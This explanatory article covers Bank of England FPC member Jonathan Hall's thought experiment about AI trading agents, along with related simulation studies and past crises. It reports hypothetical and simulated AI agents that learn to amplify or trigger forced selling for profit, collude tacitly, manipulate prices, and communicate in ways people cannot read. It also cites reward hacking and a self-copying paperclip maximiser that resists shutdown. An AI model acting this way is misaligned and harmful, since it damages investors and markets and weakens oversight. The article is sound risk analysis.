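# Jonathan Hall on AI trading agents that learn to exploit or amplify market stress

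## Who Jonathan Hall is and what he warned about

In *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech at the University of Exeter Business School on 7 May 2024, Jonathan Hall warned that AI systems that trade for profit might learn to profit from market stress and then act to make it worse. He also warned that many such systems, with similar designs and training, might all sell at the same time. Hall was talking about systems that firms might build in the future.

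Hall is an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which the UK government set up in response to the 2008 financial crisis. According to the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the FPC's main task is to identify and monitor systemic risks (risks to the UK financial system as a whole) and to act to remove or reduce them. When Hall joined in 2020, his old college, Exeter College, Oxford, reported that the committee had 13 members, including the governor of the Bank and the chief executive of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave.

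Hall judges the stability of a system by how it responds to an outside shock. A stable system absorbs the shock, while an unstable one amplifies it and may eventually collapse. Hall told his audience in Exeter that if the FPC had an enemy, it was amplification. In an earlier talk, summarised by the economic research institute NIESR, he described how the investment structures of UK pension funds amplified the market shock of autumn 2022. The funds had used borrowed money to increase their exposure to UK government bonds. When bond prices fell sharply, they needed cash at once, and many had to sell bonds to raise it. Those sales pushed prices down further and forced more sales, until the Bank of England stepped in as a buyer. The spiral did not require any fund to want lower prices.

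The FPC can try to prevent such a spiral, for example by making banks hold more capital against losses, or it can respond once the spiral is under way. Hall (2025), in *Financial stability and growth*, described the committee's mandate as a balance between efficiency and resilience, and he weighs the same two aims in his argument about AI.

Hall spent most of his working life in trading. He studied physics and philosophy at Oxford, and his career, as listed on the Bank of England's *Jonathan Hall* page, began in 1995 at Credit Suisse Financial Products, where he worked in London, Tokyo, Sydney and Hong Kong. He moved to Goldman Sachs in 2003, became a partner in 2008, and was later a portfolio manager at Eisler Capital, a hedge fund. He joined the FPC in September 2020, and his term runs to 31 December 2026. In 2024, the year of the speech, he completed a doctorate in the philosophy of mind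 at Edinburgh University.

Hall has already seen machines displace human traders once. He recalled that early in his career he would set up several possible trades before the release of US employment figures, then rush to execute the right one when the number appeared. By 2024 no sensible human believed that this could earn a reliable return, because computers had become so much faster. The precedent is narrow because that was a race of speed, and the systems in his thought experiment would also have to judge what an asset is worth or what other traders will do.

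### The market as a processor of information

Hall mainly asks whether neural networks, the technology behind most recent AI, could in theory become what he calls deep trading agents, which choose and execute trading strategies themselves, and how such agents would affect market stability. He concludes that neural networks could become such agents. He leads up to this conclusion by describing the market as an information processing system in which a human trader is one component that a machine might replace.

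The input to this system is any information that affects the price of a financial asset, such as a company's results or a change in interest rates. Human and electronic traders trade on that information, and the output is a large set of prices at which people can buy and sell. These prices help the wider economy by providing liquidity, the ease of trading an asset quickly without moving its price much, which lets a firm pass a financial risk to someone more willing to bear it. They also provide information that can, for instance, help a company decide whether to borrow now. Both uses depend on prices staying reasonably close to fair value, the price that would reflect all available information about the asset.

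Traders want a return, and hardly any set out to make prices fair. According to the efficient market hypothesis, their trading leads to roughly fair prices anyway. It does so through price impact, the change in price that a trade causes. A trader who discovers that a share is worth more than its price will buy it, which pushes the price up towards that value.

Hall accepts this only as an approximation, for two reasons. First, traders always miss some information or give it too little weight. This leaves an opening for what he calls the value trader, who looks for gaps between an asset's price and its fair value. Second, traders act under constraints that have nothing to do with value. A fund may have a mandate that lets it hold only certain assets, or a stop-loss limit, which closes a position once its loss reaches a set size. Such rules produce buying and selling that can push a price away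 from fair value, sometimes for a long time. The flow-analysis trader profits by predicting this buying and selling. She might study how funds rebalance their holdings at the end of a month, or how a trend-following fund will adjust when prices drop.

A value trader would say that a price rose because the asset had been cheap, while a flow-analysis trader would say that it rose because there were more buyers than sellers. Hall concedes that the distinction is less clear in reality, and that most human traders spend much of their effort working out what others will do. He distinguishes the two because they affect the market differently. If an asset is already cheap but a large holder still has more to sell, the flow-analysis trader will sell too, making it even cheaper.

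### How a machine would learn to trade

A neural network converts inputs into outputs through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that determines how strongly one unit affects the next, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. Networks with more than about three layers are usually called deep networks. Hall's example was GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020 with 96 layers and 175 billion adjustable numbers. Nobody can work out how such a network will behave by looking at its weights. Hall points out that the same holds for people, since we predict a colleague's behaviour by knowing her reaction function (how she responds to each situation), not by following the firing of her brain cells.

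There are two main ways to train a network. In supervised learning, the network makes predictions, and the training program compares them with the right answers and changes the weights to reduce the error. A network could learn this way to forecast tomorrow's price from today's data, but the forecast would still have to be turned into a trade. In reinforcement learning, a trading network receives the current state of the market and its own holdings, places an order or waits, and then receives a score from a rule called the reward function. Over many rounds, training changes the weights to make actions that led to higher scores more likely. The designers choose the reward function, and the network develops its strategy through training.

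When a good score is hard to write down, developers can use human feedback. The model produces two alternatives, a person picks the better one, and the process repeats. Hall compares this to the children's game of "warmer" and "colder". He credits the technique with much of the success of ChatGPT, whose answers came closer to what people wanted. He also notes a drawback, which is that developers do not know the reward function they end up with.

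### Two ways for a model to go wrong

Hall divides the possible errors into model failure, where the model does not do what its designers specified, and model misspecification, where it does, but the specification was mistaken.

His example of model failure comes from image recognition. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy took a picture that a network had correctly labelled as a panda and changed its pixels very slightly. The picture looked the same to a human, but the network now labelled it a gibbon. Hall adds that the network was so confident in the wrong answer that it would have ranked the altered panda above practically any real photograph of a gibbon. Developers can reduce the problem by training networks on examples like this.

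The worry for markets is that a tiny change in prices might flip a network's signal from "buy" to "strong sell". Anyone can see that the machine is wrong about the panda, but a supervisor could not easily tell whether a network reading prices had made an error or had found a real pattern that no human had noticed. The analogy is weaker for ordinary market noise, which is not designed to fool the network, as Goodfellow and colleagues' change was. Hall allows for both cases, asking whether the flip might happen through bad luck or malice.

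Hall illustrates misspecification with the paperclip maximiser, a story that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous. A factory owner asks a super-intelligent machine to produce as many paperclips as possible. Output soars at first, but the machine then makes itself more intelligent, copies itself so that nobody can switch it off, and eventually turns the whole universe, including the owner, into paperclips. Hall uses the story to show that intelligence and goals are independent, so enormous ability can serve a very narrow aim. He finds the prospect of a truly intelligent machine rejecting the goal as silly and choosing another "even more scary", since nobody could be confident that the new goal would suit human values any better.

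Hall gives a less fanciful example in his footnotes. An AI system trained to score highly in a computer game may circle endlessly to collect bonus points. The score is a proxy for playing well, but it stops being a good one when a system pursues it hard enough. Economists call the general pattern Goodhart's law: a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it as a target.

Trading profit is a proxy of this kind. Suppose a forced seller has pushed an asset with a fair value of £100 down to £95. A value trader buys at £95, which helps the price recover, and sells at £100 for a profit of £5. A flow-analysis trader expects the forced selling to continue, so she borrows the asset, sells it at £95, and buys it back at £88 to return it, for a profit of £7. Her purchase supports the price a little, but her earlier sale added to the fall when the forced seller most needed a buyer.

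A reward function that counts only profit ranks the second trade above the first. If an agent's reward in each period is the change in its account value, the rewards over a whole training run add up to the final value minus the starting value. That sum does not measure whether prices ended up closer to fair value or whether other people could still trade. In calm conditions the omission may do little harm, because much of the available profit comes from correcting wrong prices. Hall worries that an initial alignment between profit and the public good might not last. More data and better training can reduce model failure, but they do not fix a badly chosen goal, and a more capable agent would pursue that goal more effectively.

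### A thought experiment, and the market of its time

Hall said that the views were his own and not necessarily those of the FPC, the Bank or the FCA. He called the analysis an "extended thought experiment", said that he was not predicting that the risks would arise, and invited people who disagreed to write to him. He was describing possible future uses of deep trading agents, "rather than anything I am seeing in the market today". Milliken, who covered the speech for Reuters, also reported the concerns as largely hypothetical for now. Hall also distinguished instability in markets from instability in the financial system, which it can cause. He gave a further warning about autonomous trading agents in November 2026, reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026).

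To show what firms were using in 2024, Hall cited *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, a 2023 report by the AFM, the Dutch financial markets regulator. The AFM surveyed four major proprietary trading firms, which trade with their own money. The firms used machine learning throughout their work, continuously predicting prices so that their algorithms could change or cancel orders. But as Hall summarised the findings, they relied mostly on linear and logistic regression, not neural networks. A linear regression predicts a price change as a weighted sum of a few measurements, and a logistic regression turns a similar sum into a probability, such as the chance that the price will rise next. A person can read the weights in either to see what drives the prediction.

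The measurements were also limited to the size and balance of the orders waiting in the market, recent trends and volatility, and left out fundamental information such as a company's earnings. The firms were therefore using simple tools to predict short-term supply and demand, not to estimate fair value. Most of them thought that reinforcement learning might be promising. Four firms in one country do not represent every bank and hedge fund, but the survey supports Hall's statement that deep trading agents were not yet in common use. The survey is now dated. In AFM's *AI in the Dutch Asset Management Sector* (2026), which drew on 323 institutions, proprietary traders reported using AI to optimise trading strategies as well as to forecast prices.

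Hall built the rest of the speech around two imagined agents, one for each style of trading. "Val" trades on the gap between an asset's price and its fair value, and Hall mainly fears that many such agents would respond to a shock in the same way. "Flo" trades on what other market participants are about to do, and might learn to profit from making a shock worse.

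## An agent that learns that market stress pays

Flo is a machine version of the human flow-analysis trader, whom Hall describes as a student of psychology and constraints. She thinks people who trade on fair value are hopelessly naive. She follows auctions, which bring a large supply of an asset onto the market, and studies other traders' positions.

High-frequency trading firms, which trade in fractions of a second, already use algorithms to predict which orders are about to arrive. Some algorithms read the list of orders waiting in the market, and others submit small orders and measure the response. In "back-running", an algorithm takes the other side of a large institution's order, then quickly reverses its position and trades in the same direction as the institution, ahead of the rest of the order. These algorithms have not historically relied on deep learning, but Hall cites research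 suggesting that neural networks can predict short-term price moves from the same data.

### From prediction to amplification

Hall imagines Flo training by reinforcement learning in a market full of other active agents. Flo's trades change how those agents behave, so training adjusts its weights to their responses as well as to prices. Over many rounds, Flo encounters sudden imbalances between buyers and sellers. These hurt Val, which has bet that prices will return to fair value, but Flo can profit from them. Hall then asks why an agent that benefits from these imbalances would not act to make them larger or more likely. At the extreme, Flo might learn that an unstable market offers the best chance of outsized profits, which would give it an incentive to amplify any outside shock.

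The FPC had already warned that weaknesses in non-bank finance, such as those of the pension funds that were forced to sell in 2022, might amplify shocks. Hall calls Flo a "more active version" of the problem because it would add to the selling without being forced to.

Whether Flo moves from profiting from market stress to amplifying it depends on how it learns. Reinforcement learning strengthens an action only if a higher reward followed it during training. An agent trained on recorded prices cannot learn that its own selling deepens a fall, because those prices do not respond to its orders. To learn this, Flo would have to train in a simulated market that reacts to its trades, or in the real one.

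### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows where the profit comes from. An asset starts at a price of 100. Each unit sold lowers the price by 0.1, and each unit bought raises it by 0.1. A forced seller has 100 units to sell. If nobody else trades, the price falls steadily from 100 to 90, so the seller gets 95 per unit on average, or 9,500 in total.

If Flo predicts this sale, it can borrow 50 units and sell them first, which takes the price from 100 to 95 and brings in 4,875. The forced seller then pushes the price from 95 to 85 and receives 9,000. Flo buys back its 50 units for 4,375 as the price rises from 85 to 90. Flo gains the 500 that the forced seller loses, and the lowest price is 85 instead of 90.

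Without a forced seller, Flo sells from 100 down to 95, buys back from 95 up to 100, and gains nothing. The result changes again if a second fund's rules make it sell 40 units once the price falls below 88. The forced seller alone would not have pushed the price that low, but with Flo in the market, the price reaches 85 and triggers the second fund's sale, which takes it to 81. Flo now buys back between 81 and 86 and gains 700.

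| Who trades | Lowest price | Flo's gain | First forced seller receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced seller only | 90 | – | 9,500 |
| Flo only | 95 | 0 | – |
| Flo and forced seller | 85 | 500 | 9,000 |
| Flo, forced seller and second fund | 81 | 700 | 9,000 |

In each case, Flo's gain equals the price impact per unit, times the units Flo trades, times the units others have to sell. With one forced seller, that is 0.1 × 50 × 100 = 500. The price impact of Flo's own sale cancels out when it buys back, leaving only the fall that others' selling caused. More forced selling means more profit, so a profit-maximising agent has a reason to cause it.

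Trading costs can explain why the incentive might be hidden most of the time. If each trade costs 0.5 per unit, selling and buying back 50 units costs 50. Flo would lose 50 on a calm day and make 450 on a day with one forced seller. Making the trade every day would break even only if a forced seller appeared one day in ten. Training would therefore favour making the trade only when there were signs of forced selling. A manager who watched Flo through a quiet year might never see the behaviour, which fits Hall's warning that the incentive could stay hidden on normal days and suddenly appear when a shock hits.

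Flo might even cause the stress itself. If only the second fund is present, Flo can sell 121 units, pushing the price to 87.9 and making the fund sell 40 units. By the same formula, Flo gains 484, or 363 after costs. To do this, it would need a much larger position and a good estimate of the fund's limit.

Economists described this strategy long before Hall did. In "Predatory Trading" (2005), Markus Brunnermeier and Lasse Heje Pedersen modelled a market in which traders who know that another trader needs to sell will sell too and buy back later. The price falls too far, and the distressed trader gets less for the asset. They also showed that a trader can profit from triggering another's crisis, and that the crisis can spread to other traders and markets. The predators in their model are rational people who understand what they are doing. Hall adds that a machine might arrive at the same strategy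 through training, without anyone having chosen it.

Brunnermeier (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a working outline for the Jackson Hole symposium of central bankers, that AI creates "asymmetric understanding", meaning that an AI agent can work out how people reason and react, but people may have no dependable way to interpret the agent or predict its behaviour. If he is right, an AI predator could understand a distressed fund much better than the fund could understand it. He also argues that outsiders could not verify such an agent's objectives, so they could not detect that these had gone wrong. The claim is theoretical, but it bears directly on whether anyone would notice Flo's incentive in time.

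### How agents can collude without being told to

Flo might also learn to cooperate with similar agents at everyone else's expense. Hall explains this with a standard result from game theory. Each player does best by looking after itself in a single round, but when the same players meet repeatedly, a player often does better by cooperating until another stops, and then retaliating.

Suppose two traders both learn that an asset priced at 100 is really worth 112. Each unit they buy raises the price by 0.1, and both pay the final price. If they compete, each buys 40 units, the price rises to 108, and each makes 160. If each buys only 30, the price stops at 106 and each makes 180. One of them could cheat by buying 45 and make 202.5, a gain of 22.5. But if the other then buys 40 for the next two rounds, the cheat can make at most 160 in each, so it loses 40 in total. The traders don't have to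 communicate or make an agreement for this to work. Outsiders who sell to them get a worse price, and the price reveals less about the asset's value because it has moved only half of the way to 112 instead of two thirds.

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji tested whether learning algorithms would reach such an outcome by themselves. *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein's paper for the European Central Bank's 2026 forum in Sintra, describes their simulated market. It contains a market maker, long-term investors who do not respond to information, noise traders whose orders are unrelated to the asset's value, and speculators who receive information about that value. The researchers replaced the speculators with algorithms.

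The algorithms have no instructions to cooperate. They use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each keeps a table estimating how much every possible action will pay in every market state. After each trade, the algorithm updates the relevant estimate by mixing the old value with the new result. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another, less often as training goes on.

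The researchers compared the algorithms' profits with the low profits of competing speculators and the high profits of a perfect cartel. Hall reported that in some environments the algorithms earned almost as much as a full cartel. According to Goldstein, they colluded when the market had little noise and when it had a lot, but not in between.

When noise is low, the algorithms learn a price-trigger strategy. They trade cautiously while the price stays within a certain range and aggressively once it moves outside. In the example of the two traders, they could infer from a price of 107.5 instead of 106 that somebody had cheated, provided that noise traders rarely moved the price that far. An algorithm that has been punished often enough by aggressive trading learns to give up the immediate profit from cheating.

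When there is a lot of noise, a price jump is weak evidence of what the other speculators did. The algorithms still trade too cautiously, but because of a bias in how they learn. Suppose an algorithm's table values a bold trade at 20 and a cautious one at 15, and each new result counts for a tenth of the updated estimate. One unlucky loss of 80 on the bold trade cuts its value to 10 (nine tenths of 20, minus 8). The algorithm now chooses the cautious trade, and because it experiments less and less, it may never correct the estimate. When all the speculators undervalue bold trades in this way, they compete less and earn more. Goldstein calls the high-noise case "artificial stupidity" and the low-noise case "artificial intelligence".

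Both kinds of collusion made the market less liquid and its prices less informative. These speculators harm the market by trading too little rather than by crashing it, but lower liquidity would make Flo's other strategy more profitable. If each unit moved the price by 0.15 instead of 0.1, the forced seller in the worked example would push the price down by 15 instead of 10, and Flo would gain 750 instead of 500.

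Hall adds that collusion may be one case of a wider problem, in which AI agents develop ways of communicating that humans cannot interpret. Agents can also influence how other agents learn, which researchers call opponent shaping. Even if a firm tested Flo thoroughly before using it, contact with other firms' agents might then change Flo's behaviour.

### Algorithms that manipulate prices

A second paper by Dou, Goldstein and Ji comes closer to what Hall feared. The algorithms in their collusion study only reacted to past outcomes. In this paper, the researchers used a more advanced version, coupled Q-learning, which has some ability to anticipate how events will unfold and plan for them. They also included momentum traders, who buy when the price is rising and sell when it is falling.

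When the asset's value rose, the algorithms bought enough to push the price well above the new value, and the momentum traders followed. The algorithms then wound down their positions, and the price returned to the true value. Goldstein reports that they profited from both the exaggerated rise and the fall, at the expense of the momentum traders. The algorithms acted together without communicating, and prices became more volatile and fragile. Neither competing speculators nor the simpler algorithms produced this pattern.

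This experiment supports the central step in Hall's argument, because algorithms that learned only from profit came to amplify an outside change. It does not reproduce the whole Flo scenario. The change Goldstein describes was good news about an asset, not a crisis, and the victims chose to follow the price, unlike forced sellers. The researchers also added the momentum traders to the market themselves. The algorithms discovered how to exploit these traders, but the experiment cannot show how many of them a real market contains or how long they would keep losing money.

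### Would it work in a real market?

A trader who pushes a price down usually has to push it up again to collect any profit. In "Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage" (2004), Gur Huberman and Werner Stanzl studied when a trader could make money just from the price impact of a series of trades. They found that if the impact is permanent and does not change over time, it must be proportional to the size of the trade to rule out such manipulation. The worked example uses proportional impact, so Flo gains nothing when it trades alone and loses money once trading costs are included. The result does not cover other people's responses, and Flo profits when its selling comes before, or sets off, selling by somebody else.

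Other traders can also make the strategy lose money. Suppose that while the forced seller sells 100 units, value traders decide the asset is cheap and buy 120. Flo then has to buy back at a higher average price than it sold at, and loses 100. So Flo would learn to leave forced sellers alone in a market with plenty of confident value traders. The danger is greatest when those traders have run out of money or reached their own loss limits, as may well happen in a crisis.

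Goldstein is confident that the simulations carry over to real markets because algorithms, unlike people, cannot be influenced by knowing they are in a laboratory. But a Q-learning table can hold only a limited number of states and actions, while a real trader faces many assets, changing rules and rivals who adapt. A strategy that worked in the simulation might therefore lose money in a real market, even if the algorithm behaves in exactly the same way in both.

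Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025), in *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, built a more realistic market, calibrated to data on ten US shares. They used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network replaces the table and can choose a position of any size, and compared the AI traders with a rational trader who fully understood how prices formed. The AI traders had the right general approach, buying more when public signals pointed to higher returns and holding back when their own trades would have moved the price too much. They also reduced the effect of temporary supply shocks on prices, the opposite of what Hall fears from Flo.

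The AI traders did worse when many of them interacted. Each one's experiments added noise to the prices the others were learning from, and none could separate its own effect on the price from its rivals' effects. They cut their positions too little as they grew larger and expanded them too much as competition increased. The market was less efficient and less liquid than it would have been with rational traders. Flo's strategy depends on knowing how a price will respond to its own orders, so this difficulty suggests that such an agent would not easily learn it.

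Even so, the study does not directly test Flo. The traders that Gufler and colleagues simulated tried to maximise their return over a single period, so they had no reason to accept a loss now to set up a profit later. The researchers also ruled out tacit collusion by hiding from the traders any information that depended on past trades, which a price-trigger strategy needs. In this market, unusual demand for a share tends to fade, so the profitable response to a temporary fall is to buy, whereas Flo makes money when more selling is still to come. Together with the work of Dou, Goldstein and Ji, the study suggests that the same basic learning method can calm or destabilise a market, depending on what the agents can observe, how far ahead they plan and who else is trading.

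Human traders already profit from other people's distress, and Hall accepts that in principle they have the same incentive as Flo. In the UK, the FCA deals with this through rules against market abuse, but the usual restraints may work less well on a machine. Goldstein points out that regulators look for explicit communication or intent before they act against collusion, on the theory that people could hardly sustain it otherwise. The algorithms in his simulations colluded without either. A human who plans to drive a rival into a forced sale also has to decide to do it, and may leave emails or tell a colleague. An investigator examining Flo might find no such decision, only a set of weights that made money in training.

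### Hall's speech of November 2026

Hall gave a speech called *Principals and Agents* on 11 November 2026, according to the Bank of England's *Speeches* feed. He spoke at the CFM-Imperial Workshop on Quantitative Finance, which Deutsche Bank hosted. The next day Jakubowski reported, presumably based on this speech, Hall's view that autonomous AI trading agents could collude, amplify market volatility and threaten liquidity provision.

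Hall's argument in 2024 already included collusion and amplification, but liquidity has since become more prominent. In the earlier speech, he raised the danger to liquidity mainly when describing the simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, and did not list it among his main risks. The change matters because a market can lose liquidity without any agent attacking it, if the traders who normally buy from sellers in a hurry become more cautious. Hall was still describing what such agents could do, as he had two years earlier.

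The title recalls the principal-agent problem in economics, in which one person (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent) whose aims may differ. Brunnermeier had argued in August that delegating decisions to AI goes beyond the familiar version of this problem, because the person delegating may be unable, even in principle, to interpret the agent's decision rule.

Traders seem less worried about the near future. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, St. Clair (2026) reported on 20 November that traders expected the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while. They have an obvious interest in saying so. A firm could also let an agent run some of its trades long before it was ready to replace its human traders.

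## Many similar agents that sell at the same time

Val, Hall's other imagined agent, has no incentive to seek a crisis, because it usually makes money by moving prices closer to fair value. Hall fears that Val would be so good at this that most firms would run similar agents, which would all sell together when a shock hit.

### How success could make a market brittle

Hall imagines a brilliant human trader, perhaps a Nobel prize winner in economics, who knows how the fair price of an asset should respond to each piece of news. He sees no reason why a neural network could not one day match her. This network, Val, would train on all past price changes and all readable data about fair value until it could simulate the market. Its designers would then add limits on risk and losses, because a forecast alone does not determine how much an agent should bet.

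During a long calm period, Val takes in more data than human traders, reacts faster and earns more. Investors move their money to whoever performs best, so the humans lose their funding and leave. Hall calls this process autocatalytic, meaning it reinforces itself. Prices also come closer to fair value, which helps everyone who relies on them.

As more money chases the same gaps, however, the gaps shrink, and a fund has to borrow more to keep up its returns. Suppose a strategy earns 4% a year on the assets it holds. Ignoring interest, a fund with £5 of assets for every £1 of its own money earns 20%. If competition cuts the 4% to 1%, the fund needs £20 of assets for every £1 to earn the same 20%. A 5% fall in the value of its assets would then wipe the fund out, compared with a 20% fall before. Hall makes an exception for agents that collude, since they could protect their returns without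 the extra borrowing.

Hall explains why efficiency is not enough by citing the ecologist Robert Ulanowicz, who measures an ecosystem's health by both its efficiency and its resilience. Resilience depends on reserves and redundancy, such as a second source of food that a predator rarely needs. Natural ecosystems cluster in a "window of viability" between too little efficiency and too little resilience. Hall does not calculate where such a window would lie for a financial market.

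Hall doubts that AI could make markets more efficient without reducing their resilience. One reason is the extra borrowing. Another is that, as in the panda example, a tiny change in prices might flip Val's signal from "buy" to "strong sell".

For example, suppose a model adds up 1,000 price measurements, each with a weight of plus or minus 0.01. If every measurement moves by 0.1 in the direction that lowers the total, the total falls by 1. If they each move by 0.1 in random directions, most of the changes cancel out, and the total typically moves by only about 0.03. An attacker is therefore more likely than ordinary market noise to cause a flip. Goodfellow and colleagues also found that an image altered to fool one network often fools others, even when their designs differ. If trading models share this weakness, a false signal could affect many firms at once.

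Val could also fail without such an error if the world changed in a way its training did not cover. Engineers can let a network keep learning, but it may then adjust too strongly to new data and overwrite what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In 2024 Hall thought people still handled this trade-off better than neural networks.

### Would the agents really be alike?

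Hall does not treat herding as inevitable. He accepts that even if machines replaced every human trader, "Val and its cousins" might be just as diverse as those traders, for example if they learned from different data or aimed for profits over different periods. He also thinks it quite possible that AI would increase diversity at first and reduce it only later.

Hall's intuition is that the agents would converge if firms agreed on the best design and models became able to use all machine-readable data. Nobody would then have a financial reason to fund an alternative. But AI also produces new data, as Hall notes, so the second condition may be hard to meet.

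Human traders differ partly because none of them can read everything. Each knows different things and makes different mistakes, which helps explain why the market as a whole does better than any individual in it. These differences also mean that when some sell, others may see a reason to buy. A market of perfectly rational agents that all used one model would lose this protection.

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper for the European Central Bank (ECB), tested whether AI agents of the same design act alike. They simulated a mutual fund with 50 investors. Twenty always keep their shares, while 30 AI agents each choose whether to redeem a share now for a payment of 1 or to stay. The fund has to sell 1.25 of assets to pay out 1, so every redemption hurts those who stay. If *W* investors redeem, and θ (theta) is the strength of the economy on a scale from 0 to 1,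 each investor who stays receives:

2θ × (50 − 1.25*W*) / (50 − *W*)

When θ is 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody redeems, but only 0.79 if the other 29 agents all do. An agent should redeem if θ is below 0.5 and stay if θ is above 0.77, whatever the others do. Between those values, its best choice depends on what it expects the others to do.

The researchers filled all 30 places with the same kind of agent. In some runs the agents were Q-learning algorithms, which learned by trial and error over 500,000 rounds. In others they were copies of DeepSeek R1, a 2025 language model, which received a description of the game and reasoned about it without practice.

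| Version of the game | Q-learning agents | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| All agents know θ | All redeem below about 0.56 and all stay above it | Some redeem and some stay between 0.5 and 0.77 |
| The fund may also default | Excessive redemptions until θ reaches about 0.85 | Almost no change |
| Each agent sees a slightly different estimate of θ, with no default | Some redeem and some stay, with more redemptions than theory predicts when the estimates are noisy | All follow a similar rule, close to what theory predicts |

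The language models disagreed even though they were identical and had the same instructions. When θ was 0.55, they correctly worked out that staying would pay only if no more than about 13 others redeemed, but they didn't know how many would. Some expected the other models to choose the outcome best for everyone, some expected them to be cautious, and some assumed that each choice was equally likely. So firms that use the same model will not necessarily trade the same way.

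The Q-learning agents came closer to what Hall fears. In the version with default, the fund's investments return 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise. The average return is the same as in the version without default, so the risk should not matter to an investor who cares only about averages. But each default cuts a Q-learning agent's estimate of the value of staying by a tenth. When θ is 0.8 and nobody redeems, staying is worth 1.6 on average. Five defaults in a row would cut an agent's estimate from 1.6 to 0.94, below the certain payment of 1.

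The chance of five defaults in a row is 1 in 3,125, but the agents had many opportunities to encounter such a run during training. An agent that has switched to redeeming may never correct its estimate, like the overcautious speculators in the collusion study. Anand and colleagues call this the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's cat, which got burned once and then avoided cold stoves as well. The agent's redemptions also make staying less attractive to the others.

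The speculators' caution had raised their profits, but the fund investors harmed themselves. The ECB's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) calls this a "lose-lose" outcome. The bias towards redeeming was weaker when defaults were less severe. When investors got back 0.75 after a default instead of nothing, with the average return unchanged, they stopped redeeming at a level of θ about 0.2 lower.

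Giving the Q-learning agents slightly different information also stopped them from all acting together, which supports Hall's point that different data could keep agents diverse. But the differences had to be large enough. When the fund could default and the agents' estimates were nearly identical, almost all the agents redeemed again at most levels of θ.

The experiment is much simpler than the market in Hall's argument. It uses Q-learning tables rather than deep trading agents, its investors do not borrow, and no run mixed the two kinds of agent. It does show that agents with the same design can behave differently, and that agents can behave alike for no good reason.

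### When everyone has the same limit

Agents with different forecasts may still sell at the same time if they have similar loss limits. In an invented example, ten funds each hold 20 units of an asset, and each unit sold lowers the price by 0.1. Bad news takes the price from 100 to 97.

If all ten funds have a stop-loss limit at 97, they sell 200 units between them, and the price falls by another 20, to 77. Each fund meant to limit its loss to 3 per unit, but sells at an average price of 87 and loses 13. If the limits are instead at 97, 94, 91 and so on, only one fund sells at first. Its 20 units take the price to 95, which is above the next limit, so the selling stops.

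Borrowing can remove this protection. Suppose each fund borrows to hold 30 units instead of 20. One fund's sale now lowers the price by 3, from 97 to 94, and triggers the next fund's limit. That fund's sale lowers the price to 91 and triggers another, until all ten have sold and the price is 67. The price would have fallen just as far if all the limits had been the same. Differences between the funds' limits therefore help only if they are large compared with the effect of each fund's sale.

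The example leaves out buyers. If the asset is still worth 97, anyone with cash could buy it at 77 and expect to make 20 per unit, which is a reason to keep cash ready. But a fund that waits for a crash earns little until one comes, and in Hall's story investors have spent years moving money away from traders who earned less than Val.

### Three crises without AI

Hall said that he had "seen this movie before". When he started trading in the mid-1990s, the most admired hedge fund was Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), whose founders included Nobel prize winners. Banks and other funds were hiring mathematicians to make similar trades, which Hall suspects is why he got a job despite being a physicist with no experience of finance. A senior trader told him, only half joking, that "the more you do, the more you make".

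According to *Hedge Funds and the Collapse of Long-Term Capital Management*, the hedge fund LTCM had about $4.8 billion of its own money at the start of 1998 and had borrowed roughly 25 times as much. It nearly collapsed after Russia's financial crisis that August. James Leach, who chaired a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives, told a hearing that the fund had needed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and a group of 14 banks to stay solvent.

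The US General Accounting Office found in *Long-Term Capital Management* that weak checks by banks and brokers let the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management grow too large and borrow too much. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets, a group of US regulators, warned in *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) that excessive borrowing can spread one institution's problems to others.

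LTCM supports Hall's claim that success attracts imitators and debt. It also shows that human limits do not guarantee a diverse market, so the question is whether AI would make crowding worse than people already do. Hall says the fund's estimates of its possible losses left out periods as turbulent as 1987. Val could learn from the crises of 1987 and 1998, but not from a kind of crisis that had never happened.

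#### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Computers played a much larger part in the flash crash, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes an edited summary of the joint report by two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Markets were already nervous that day about government debt in Europe. The value of waiting buy orders in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index, had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 pm.

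At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. It used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency trading firms bought some of the first contracts, but they rarely hold more than three or four thousand in total. They had built up about 3,300 by 2:41, when they began selling about 2,000 of them. Their rapid trading added to the volume, so the program sold faster. The E-mini fell about 3% in four minutes.

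With too few other buyers, the high-frequency firms passed contracts among themselves like a "hot potato". In about 15 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, while the price fell another 1.7%. Then an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price soon began to recover. The mutual fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by then, and it sold the rest over the next six minutes while the price was rising.

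The size of the order therefore cannot explain the crash by itself. It made up only 1.3% of the E-mini contracts traded that day, and the same company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell the same number. The damage came from selling quickly, without regard to price, when few buyers were available.

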